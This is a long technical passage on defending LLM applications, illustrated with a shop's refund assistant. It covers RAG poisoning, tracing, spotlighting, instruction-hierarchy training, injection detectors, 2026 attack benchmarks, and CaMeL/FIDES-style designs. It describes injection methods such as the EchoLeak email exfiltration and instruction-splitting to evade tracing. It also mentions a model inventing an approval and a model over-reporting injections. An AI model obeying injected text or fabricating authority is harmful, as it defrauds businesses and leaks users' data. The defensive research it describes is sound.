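When a false answer gets through, staff need to find out where it came from. AttnTrace does this using attention weights, numbers inside a model that indicate how much each token draws on earlier ones. Averaging the weights over a whole passage works poorly because only a few tokens, often full stops, carry a useful signal. Also, when several planted passages support the same answer, the model's attention spreads across them, so each one looks less important.

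To deal with the first problem, AttnTrace averages only the five tokens in each passage with the highest weights. To deal with the second, it repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, so that fewer planted ones appear together:

score(passage) = (1/30) × Σ average weight of its top five tokens

The sum runs over the selections that include the passage. Staff can then examine the highest-scoring passages.

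Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on answers that PoisonedRAG had corrupted, with five planted texts per question and 50 retrieved passages. Of the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, 96% were planted on Natural Questions, 95% on HotpotQA and 89% on MS MARCO. The best earlier method, TracLLM, reached 89%, 80% and 78%. AttnTrace took 6 to 9 seconds per answer, compared with 96 to 144 seconds for TracLLM. On long documents with injected instructions, 96% to 99% of the five segments AttnTrace ranked highest contained part of an instruction, but they included only 78% to 85% of all such segments.

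AttnTrace also worked on commercial models whose attention weights aren't public, with the calculation run on Llama 3.1 8B instead. With three planted claims per question, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 42% of the time. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest reduced this to 4%, the same rate as without an attack. AttnTrace still found the planted text every time when it was written to attract little attention. Splitting an instruction into four pieces evaded AttnTrace more effectively, and the top five segments covered 77% to 87% of the pieces.

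*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a system that looks for the exact words responsible for a false answer. It records the passages and prompt behind every answer. When someone reports a bad answer, it hides one passage at a time and reruns the model to see which removal weakens the false answer most. It then repeats this with sentences and phrases inside that passage, and finally cuts the phrase down to the shortest stretch that still affects the answer. This needs no access to the inside of the model. To limit reruns, the system tests at most five passages, five sentences and twelve phrases in each round.

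Cui and Liu scored the result with F1, which measures how well the selected characters overlap with the planted ones and equals 1 for a perfect match. Across five attacks and six models, the averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO. Earlier methods scored no more than 0.14 on Natural Questions, but that comparison is rather unfair because they select whole passages. Versions that the researchers adapted to select shorter stretches scored 0.31 to 0.82 on four of the models.

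In the same study, the newer GPT-5 mini abstained on 88% to 97% of questions when given poisoned passages, and gave a traceable planted answer on only 3% to 10%. Abstaining is much safer than repeating the false claim, but an attacker who only wants to stop customers from getting an answer would still succeed.

Tracing can find planted claims and instructions, but only after someone has noticed the harm. AttnTrace ranks passages by how much they influenced an answer, not by whether they are true, so it would rank the returns page highly even when the answer is correct. Staff still have to know that 90 days is wrong. If the false rule came from a saved note, the trace will lead to the note, and staff will need the note's recorded source to find the review it came from.

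Neither tool is designed to catch an unsupported claim, because no passage caused it. But rerunning the model with every passage hidden can help staff diagnose one. If the assistant still gives a 45-day refund period, the model probably supplied the figure itself, and deleting documents won't fix the error.

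## Keeping outside text from giving orders

If a review contains an order to pay a refund, an assistant may pay it without saying so, and checks on its answers can't stop that. To prevent it, developers can mark the outside text, train the model to treat it differently, change how the model represents it, or screen it with a separate detector before the model reads it.

These methods target orders, so they don't stop the assistant from repeating a planted claim such as the 90-day refund period.

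### Marking the text

The cheapest method requires no training. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, call it spotlighting. The application alters outside text in a visible way before adding it to the context. The standing instructions describe the alteration and tell the model never to obey text that has it. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, tried three versions:

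- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the passage.
- Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so that "the coat runs small" becomes "the^coat^runs^small".
- Encoding rewrites the passage in a standard code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

They tested these methods on 1,000 documents, each containing a simple order to drop the task and reply with one keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, it followed the order at least half the time. Telling it not to obey made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the attack's success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. In a question-answering task with datamarking, the attack still succeeded 8% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4. Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters alone, because an attacker who learns the markers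 can type them too.

Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them badly, and the researchers noticed that decoding sometimes led to hallucinations. A defence against prompt injection can therefore cause hallucination on a weak model, though GPT-4 read encoded text without much trouble. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the attacks were variations on a single crude order, so the rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker would achieve now.

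It is also unclear why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues think the markers give the model a continuous signal of where the text came from. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers instead found that markers inserted every eight characters in emails worked mainly by breaking the words of the injected order into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to react to them. They therefore expected the defence to work poorly against attacks in some other languages.

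If Google's explanation is right, spotlighting works more by disguising the injected order than by identifying its source. That would fit the evidence on role confusion, since models infer the speaker partly from how a text sounds, and broken-up words sound less like a user. Researchers could check by measuring the Userness of marked text with and without an explanation of the marking in the standing instructions. If Userness fell equally in both cases, explaining the marking would be adding little to the effect.

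Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### Training a model to rank its sources

An instruction hierarchy ranks whose instructions prevail when they conflict. Geng and colleagues showed that models from 2024 mostly failed to infer such a ranking from role tags. Developers can train models to follow one, however. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, an early attempt published that year, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to reply as though any conflicting lower-ranked instructions weren't there.

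OpenAI returned to the idea in March 2026 with a training dataset called IH-Challenge. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* explains how it differs from the 2024 version, which had three levels and used language models as judges. The new one has four levels, with system text ranked highest, followed by developer, user and tool text. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, simple Python scripts decide which to reward, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A script can reliably check whether a reply stayed under 50 words, as the developer asked, when a tool result contained an instruction to write 200, though it can't judge tone.

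Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *IH-Challenge* that this training raised GPT-5 mini's robustness score from 84.1% to 94.1%, reducing failures from 15.9% to 5.9%. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) trained models to reason about which instruction should take priority. Their scores on conflicting instructions rose by about 20 percentage points, and attack success rates fell by up to 20 points.

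OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) attributes many safety and reliability problems to models prioritizing the wrong instruction. That may be right for injection. But ranking instructions doesn't help the assistant determine whether a 45-day refund period exists, so this training isn't an obvious remedy for hallucination.

A ranking also doesn't cover instructions that conflict with nothing. Suppose a review contains an order to end every reply by recommending another shop. If neither the retailer nor the customer has forbidden this, a model that only ranks instructions might comply. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, gives tool outputs no authority by default, so the model should treat any instruction inside them as information, whether or not it conflicts with another. A developer or user can still delegate authority to a tool output,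 for example by asking the assistant to follow the steps on the exchange page.

### Training on planted orders

Chen and colleagues developed two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that train a model on examples of injection. StruQ divides the input into an instruction part and a data part, separated by reserved tokens. Ordinary software deletes any copies of those tokens from the outside text, so an attacker can't forge the boundary. The researchers then train the model on examples in which the data part contains an extra instruction and the correct reply ignores it. This resembles the parameterised query that Willison hoped to borrow from databases, but both parts still enter the model in one stream, and the model learns to keep them apart without any guarantee that it always will.

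SecAlign adds an example of the wrong behaviour. A training example for the retailer might contain:

- an instruction to summarise what customers think of the coat's fit
- data consisting of three reviews, one of which also contains an order to reply with the shop's opening hours
- a preferred reply that summarises the reviews
- a rejected reply that gives the opening hours

Developers can produce such examples automatically by taking the instruction from one ordinary training example and inserting it into the data of another. Training then makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the examples:

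loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( p(preferred) ÷ p₀(preferred) ) − ln( p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply after reading the instruction and data, and *p₀* is the same probability for a copy frozen before this training began. As in the abstention formula, σ converts a number into a probability, and β controls how sharply the loss responds to changes.

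At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the summary and halves the probability of the opening hours. The term in square brackets is then ln 4. With β set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, σ(ln 4) is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. StruQ only trains the model to make the summary more likely, whereas SecAlign also trains it to make the reply that obeys the planted order less likely.

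The weakness is that training covers a limited range of planted instructions, so the model may learn to recognise those instead of learning not to follow any instructions in data. Ye and colleagues suspected this kind of memorisation in models that resist familiar attacks.

### Changing how the model represents data

ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues, gives a word one embedding in instructions and another in data. It splits the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, leaving instruction tokens unchanged. For example, the two-number embedding (0.8, 0.6) becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The original and rotated embeddings have an inner product of zero, so the model receives two clearly different inputs for the same word. Rotation preserves the lengths of embeddings and the angles between data words, so the words within a review keep their relations to one another.

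Like datamarking, ASIDE puts its signal on every part of the passage instead of only at the edges. But ASIDE leaves the words intact, and an attacker can't reproduce the rotation by typing text. The researchers reported better separation of instructions from data, and more resistance to injection, without training the model on attacks. An injected order still passes through the same network after rotation, though, and can affect the reply.

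The application also has to identify which text is data. If developers paste retrieved passages into the customer's message, as some do, the passages can't be rotated separately. The retailer also can't use ASIDE, StruQ or SecAlign with a commercial model that it can't retrain. It can only choose a model whose developer has done similar work, mark the outside text, or screen it. None of these would necessarily help when the model invents a manager's approval, because the approval doesn't come from outside text.

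### Screening retrieved text

A detector examines retrieved text before the main model reads it, and the application can drop or quarantine whatever the detector flags. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a detector with about half a billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. This detector reads the user's question together with the retrieved text and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious.

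Rai had one model write 5,233 pairs of question and text, and a larger model from another family label them without seeing the first model's labels. The two agreed on 95%. Rai trained the detector on agreed examples to write a short reason followed by a label, and compared it with other detectors on 659 more:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 68.8% | 12.9% |
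| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta, for unsafe content generally) | 43.7% | 45.9% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M (Meta, for injection) | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Rai's model before training | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| Rai's model after training | 99.4% | 2.6% |

Both columns matter because Prompt-Guard catches slightly more attacks than ProtectAI's classifier but flags more than two-thirds of harmless texts. Rai attributes these false alarms to the instructions in ordinary documents. For example, an instruction to delete earlier output is normal in a disk program's manual but suspicious in a news story. On 120 pairs of texts that put the same sentence in a harmless setting and a malicious one, Rai's detector labelled both texts correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI's and 9% for Prompt-Guard.

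Rai's detector gained less from reading the user's question than the paper's title suggests. With the question hidden, it still caught 98.7% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of harmless texts. Most of its lead over the other detectors probably comes from training on the same kind of material as the test. The same model wrote the training and test sets and reused attack templates across them, which gave Rai's detector an advantage the others didn't have. Rai hasn't tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

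The detector misses almost all planted false claims. It flagged only two of the 300 false passages Rai gave it from PoisonedRAG, whereas the same small model had flagged 14.3% of them before training. Training it to detect orders therefore made it worse at detecting false claims, though neither version would have protected the retailer from the false 90-day review. Rai regards such passages as outside the detector's purpose and recommends a separate fact check.

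As with claim-checking software, most flags will be false alarms when real problems are rare. If one in every 1,000 retrieved texts contains an injection, Rai's detector will also flag about 26 harmless texts for every 1,000 it checks, and Prompt-Guard will flag about 689.

### Attack success in 2026

The most widely quoted recent figures come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions to mislead AI agents and kept the attacks that worked on several models. An attack counts as successful if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making a payment.

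In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. An attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark did best, at 16.5%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, only slightly below GPT-5.5's 20.8%, and the rates for two other versions of GPT-5.6 were 30.4% and 43.9%.

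Anthropic reported these results for its competitors, so they warrant some caution. However, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some.

If the 15 attempts were independent, a 2.0% chance overall would mean about 0.13% per attempt (1 − 0.98^(1/15)). But Anthropic also gives the measured rate for a single attempt, which is 0.2%. Working forwards from the single-attempt rates gives the same kind of mismatch for other models:

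| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

These gaps are too large to come from rounding. The attempts aren't independent because they share a scenario and a model, and some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. As an extreme example, if attacks always succeeded in 2 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 98, an attacker's chance of success would be 2% after one attempt and still 2% after fifteen.

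Another test in the July card comes close to that extreme. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 tasks in which Opus 5 controlled a computer through its screen. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one task. If attempts had succeeded independently at that rate in every task, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine tasks.

So an average success rate is a poor guide to how a particular application will fare. The retailer's assistant may resemble the 13 safe tasks or the one that kept failing. A benchmark with fixed attacks also leaves out what a real attacker learns from each failed attempt.

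By September, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 had a 1.0% chance of being misled within 15 attempts. Opus 5 was at 4.8%, more than double its July figure. The new attacks probably explain much of the rise, but the test also differed because safety filters now passed some requests to Opus 4.8. Most models from other companies were between 24% and 53%, and the best of them was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%.

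Nearly all of Fable 5.1's failures came when it controlled a computer through its screen, where an attacker had a 4.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The chance was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use, but the coding figure was higher in the next test.

### Attackers that adapt

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. It also tests its models against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. For the September card, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for coding tasks. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded with the models' written reasoning turned on. The added protection is a set of probes that screen tool results for injected orders, plus, in the browser test, a classifier that can block the model's actions.

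| Test | Opus 5 | Opus 5, protected | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.4% | not reported | 0.1% | not reported |
| Screen control, Shade | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, attacks by professional testers | 2.09% | 0% | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, earlier Shade | 2.68% | 0.39% | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 90.93% | 18.21% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

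The success rate against Opus 5 ranges from under 1% to 91%, depending on the test. The stronger Shade attacker had unusual advantages, because it practised on the same 40 coding scenarios that Gray Swan then used to score it, with 200 attempts at each. Few criminals could practise like that against the retailer's assistant. But the result shows that a search can find successful attacks, which a low score on a fixed benchmark can't rule out.

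Fable 5.1's coding results are hard to interpret because Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests pass suspicious ones to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to mislead. In the earlier coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. A safeguard against misuse had made the system more open to injection, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. No attack succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, 369 in the earlier test and 2,826 in the stronger one. This is encouraging but inconclusive, because the filters may have diverted the attacks most likely to work.

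The zeros for web browsing also need careful interpretation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from the July card, in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The article notes that this required both layers of protection, and that the rate was 3.7% without them. The sample is also too small to rule out a low rate of vulnerability. If 2.3% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would miss them all about one time in twenty. Anthropic also explains in the September card that testers developed its browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so newer models didn't face attacks designed for them.

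Published defences do worse against determined attackers than their original papers suggest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that adaptive attackers defeated most of the defences tested. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. At a security conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for Pillar Security, called it an unsolved architectural problem because models have no reliable way to enforce different privileges within a single sequence of tokens (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

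Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, thinks prevention is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The September results support both points. The newer models resist known attacks much better than Opus 4.8, but a trained attacker still got through in nearly every coding scenario. The improvement helps retailers, but an assistant that can pay refunds still needs limits that don't depend on the model's judgement.

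### The cost of too much suspicion

A model that ignored all outside text would get a perfect score on all of these benchmarks, but it couldn't tell the customer how to exchange her coat. A model that uses outside text but gives it too little weight also makes mistakes that attack success rates don't measure.

Many legitimate documents contain instructions. The exchange page might include an instruction for customers to leave the labels on and one for staff to check the order number first. The assistant should pass on the first and follow the second. Examples like SecAlign's, in which the model should ignore every order in the data, don't teach the model to do either. A developer would need to add examples in which a document's instructions are part of the answer, or the user has asked the model to carry them out. The retailer could also explicitly delegate authority to its policy pages,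 as OpenAI's rules allow, provided the application can tell those pages from reviews.

A model can also become too suspicious of the user. A customer who writes "ignore my last message, I've found the receipt" sounds a little like an attacker, but she is entitled to change her request. Guo and colleagues warn that models trained on an instruction hierarchy can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. therealjhuber describes Claude reporting an injection that didn't exist, which may also be due to excess suspicion, though one anecdote can't establish that.

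A detector is also worth less when the model behind it already resists injected orders. Suppose one in 1,000 retrieved texts contains an order to pay a £120 refund, and the model follows 2% of such orders. Without a detector, the retailer loses an average of £2.40 per 1,000 texts. Rai's detector would save £2.39 of that, but its 26 false alarms would cost £52 if each took £2 of staff time. The detector would pay for itself only if a successful attack cost more than about £2,600, which a leak of customers' card details easily could.

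Even this calculation is favourable to the detector, because it assumes that the detector catches attacks that fool the model as often as those that fail. On one model, Gupta and Tembey found that their injection detector was much better at recognising failed attacks than successful ones.

Anthropic reports how much its probes reduce successful attacks, but not the false alarm rate in the same tests, so an outsider can't do this calculation for the probes. The retailer can measure both errors itself by giving the assistant the same instruction from different sources. "Offer an exchange within 60 days" should change the reply when it comes from the shop's own exchange page and have no authority when it comes from a review. The assistant is too trusting if it follows the instruction from both sources and too suspicious to be useful if it follows it from neither.

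## Limiting what a misled application can do

Even the models that best resist injection sometimes follow an injected instruction, and training against injection doesn't stop a model from inventing a manager's approval. The retailer should therefore assume that its assistant will sometimes make these mistakes, and limit what the application can do as a result. Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because the model may misread a limit written into its standing instructions.

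### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an LLM application: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

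An application's channels for sending data out are easy to overlook, because loading an image or displaying a link can be enough to carry data to an outside server. Willison lists demonstrations of this kind of data theft in ChatGPT, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and many other products, going back to April 2023. The companies usually responded by blocking the channel, not by stopping the model from obeying injected instructions. When people connect their own assistant to tools from several sources, no company blocks these channels for them.

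Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their emails and files, had all three capabilities when the security company Aim Security found a flaw in it called EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, its search could retrieve that email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led Copilot to write a reply that caused the employee's software to send confidential details to an outside server, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past a detector for injected instructions, a filter on links in replies, and a list of sites that the software was allowed to contact.

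Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers, and GCVE's public record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also lists exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to take data from a product in use. That seems overstated, since the only known attack was the researchers' own demonstration, and Willison's list of similar demonstrations starts two years earlier.

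A related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, shows why the restriction has to apply where the agent runs. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers could have missed it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea from theft to other kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

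- it processes inputs that may be untrustworthy
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

If a job needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. In Meta's main example, an email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to the real inbox, or send mail only when the recipient is trusted or the user has approved the draft. An agent's capabilities can also change during a session. For example, it might search the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

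Meta's broader third property matters to the retailer because it covers refunds. An order to refund a stranger changes something but steals no data, so Willison's rule doesn't cover it. The refund assistant has all three of Meta's properties. Keeping reviews out of refund chats wouldn't remove the first, because the customer herself may be the attacker, and the assistant needs the order records, which give it the second. The shop therefore has to limit the third by putting a reliable check on payments.

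Meta applies the rule to one session at a time, which leaves a gap for applications with memory. If the assistant saves a note after reading a review, that note can carry the reviewer's instruction into a later session that contains no reviews. The retailer has to treat such notes as outside text too.

### Planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues published a more detailed design, CaMeL, in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL improves on his own 2023 design. In both designs, one model plans the work and never sees outside text, while a second model reads outside text and can't call tools.

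Suppose a logged-in customer asks the retailer's assistant to email her a summary of what reviewers think of the coat's fit. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The planning model reads her request, but no reviews. It writes a short program to fetch the coat's reviews, have the reading model summarise the comments on fit, look up her email address and send her the summary.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It gives the reviews to the reading model and stores the summary without showing it to the planning model.
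3. The software labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything made from a value inherits the labels, so the summary keeps a record that it came from reviews.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the shop's policy. It sends this email because the address came from the customer's account, although strangers supplied the material for the text.

If a review contains an instruction to send the customer's order history to a stranger, the planning model never reads it and the reading model can't act on it. The program has no step that fetches the history. This protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

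The final check addresses a weakness in Willison's original design. Suppose the customer had asked the assistant to email a reviewer at the address in his review. The reading model would have to extract the address, and planted text could make it return the attacker's address instead. CaMeL would label the address as coming from a review, so the software could refuse to send the email or ask the customer to approve it.

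CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in a standard test, but it also greatly reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software and 629 cases in which planted text tries to divert the agent. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without a defence and 0.2% (about one case) with CaMeL. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 82.7% to 38.0%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of the 97 tasks.

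Both groups compared CaMeL with their own systems. CaMeL can ask the user to approve blocked actions, but Hempel and colleagues ran it without anyone to do so. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a much higher completion rate of 67% and attribute it to the CaMeL paper, but the entry in their reference list is for a different paper. The loss in completion rate probably depends a good deal on the set-up.

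This design sacrifices some capability because the planning model has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. It can't easily plan for a request such as "do whatever the returns page tells me to do next". Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes 11 researchers who accept this trade-off and deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A shop's assistant may lose less capability than a general assistant would, because its job is narrow.

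*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that control a computer through its screen. The planning model had to prepare for whatever might appear, so its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add a step to the program, but a fake notice on a web page could mislead the reading model and send the agent down the wrong branch.

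### Planning one step at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built at Microsoft. FIDES lets the planning model choose each step after seeing the trusted parts of the previous step's results. It stores the untrusted parts separately and shows the model only a name for each.

When the next step depends on untrusted text, the planning model can send a question to a reading model and restrict the form of the answer. For example, the question might be whether any review mentions a broken zip, with only yes or no allowed. A planted review could make the answer wrong, but a yes or no is only one bit of information, which is too little to carry an instruction.

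FIDES also has exact rules for combining labels. If the software joins two pieces of text, *x* and *y*, then

possible writers of the result = writers of *x* ∪ writers of *y*

permitted readers of the result = readers of *x* ∩ readers of *y*

Suppose the assistant combines a review, which a stranger may have written and anyone may read, with a customer's order record, which only the customer and the staff may read. The result may include a stranger's text, and only the customer and the staff may read it. Before a tool call, the software can apply two checks. It allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it, and it sends information only to people permitted to read it.

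In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 by hiding untrusted text, and adding its policy checks reduced it to zero. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
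| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with the same policy checks. It completed far fewer than an agent with no defence, averaging about 50% across the four areas instead of 84%. Some of the failures were intended, because several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the names of stored values. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, did better.

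The zero also depended on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark used, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be. The retailer doesn't know that. If it labels its product descriptions as trusted when a supplier can edit them, both designs will let an order through.

### Safe actions and false summaries

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that planted text can still make a summary wrong. In their example, an email contains an instruction to produce an empty summary. The reading model follows it, and the agent sends the empty summary to the right person. When counting successful attacks, they also excluded some that changed only the wording of a message, because those attacks didn't change what the agent did.

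CaMeL's separation of planning from reading has the same limit. In the coat example, a planted review could make the reading model write that the manufacturer has recalled the coat. The software would then send the customer this false warning, because her address is genuine and she is allowed to receive the text. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring trusted sources for the content as well as the decision, but then the assistant could never send a summary of reviews. A milder option is to show the label in the email, so the customer can see that the warning came from a review.

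Other defences of this kind leave the same gap. Hempel and colleagues treat harm from the text of a reply alone as out of scope, and Meta does the same for hallucination and misinformation in an agent's answers. The retailer therefore still needs to check its assistant's claims against evidence, even if no outsider can make the assistant take an action.

### The refund rule as code

Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL also assumes the user's request is honest. A customer who isn't entitled to a refund could ask for one, and the planning model might include the payment in its program, so the shop needs a rule that applies no matter who misled the model.

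The rule should run in software that sits between the model and the payment system. The model can submit an order number to this software but has no other way to trigger a payment. The software gets everything else from the order database and an authenticated message log, neither of which the model can change. The shop's server records in the log what each logged-in customer sent and when. To avoid interpreting free text, the shop can give customers a refund button that creates a log entry with the order number.

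```
def decide_refund(logged_in_customer, order_number):
    order = order_database.find(order_number)
    request = message_log.find_open_refund_request(
        logged_in_customer, order_number)

    if order is None or order.customer != logged_in_customer:
        return "refuse"
    if request is None or order.already_refunded:
        return "refuse"
    if days_between(order.date, request.date) > 30:
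        return "refuse"
    if order.amount > 200:
        return "send to staff"
    return "pay order.amount to the original card"
```

The customer's identity comes from her login, and the amount and card come from the order. The table shows what happens when the assistant calls this function for good and bad reasons.

| Why the assistant tries to pay | What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
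| A review orders a refund while a customer is asking about sizes | No refund request in the log | Refused |
| The assistant invents a manager's approval for the coat | A request made 41 days after purchase | Refused |
| A saved note gives the customer 60 days | A request made 41 days after purchase | Refused |
| A customer asks to return an £80 scarf after 12 days | A valid request and an £80 order | £80 paid |
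| A customer asks to return a £250 jacket after 5 days | A valid request above the limit | Sent to staff |

An injected order and an invented approval both fail because the function has no input for either. If managers can make exceptions, they should record them from their own accounts in the order system, where the function can read them. The function should never accept a quotation of the approval from the model, since Fable 5.1 supplied one that the user hadn't written.

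Suppose the customer asked for a refund on day 10 and then changed her mind. If the log still contained her request on day 50, an injected instruction could trigger a payment, because the function counts the days up to the request. The code therefore looks for an open request, and the application has to close it when she cancels. The server should also check and pay in a single operation, or two simultaneous calls could both pass the check and refund the order twice.

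This code doesn't protect the shop from someone who has stolen a customer's password, or from a wrong date in the database. It also has to match the shop's policy. If the shop shortens the refund period but changes only the web page, the assistant will quote the new period while the code still applies the old one. Storing the number of days in one place, for both the page and the code to use, would prevent that.

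Security policies get harder to maintain as the number of tools grows. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's own warning that users have to write and maintain these policies. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations to have duplicated and inconsistent rules, and recommend keeping all rules in one central system written in a language designed for the purpose.

### Who writes the policy, and what gets around it

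A shop has only a few actions worth protecting, so its staff can write the policies by hand instead of having a language model write them. Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy, has been tested with both human-written and model-written policies. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), people wrote the policies, and no attack succeeded in the areas of AgentDojo that the researchers tested. The agent still completed about 60% of the banking tasks and 88% of the office tasks while under attack. When Hempel and colleagues had a model derive a policy from each task, 11.5% of attacks succeeded. The two tests differed in other ways, so the source of the policies may not explain the whole gap.

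A check on tool calls also works only if the agent has no other way to get the same result. *AgentCap* (2026) checks calls at this point too, and forwards each one only after authorising it. That is enough for the refund assistant if it can only call the shop's tools. But a coding agent can write and run a script that contacts a server or changes files without making a tool call.

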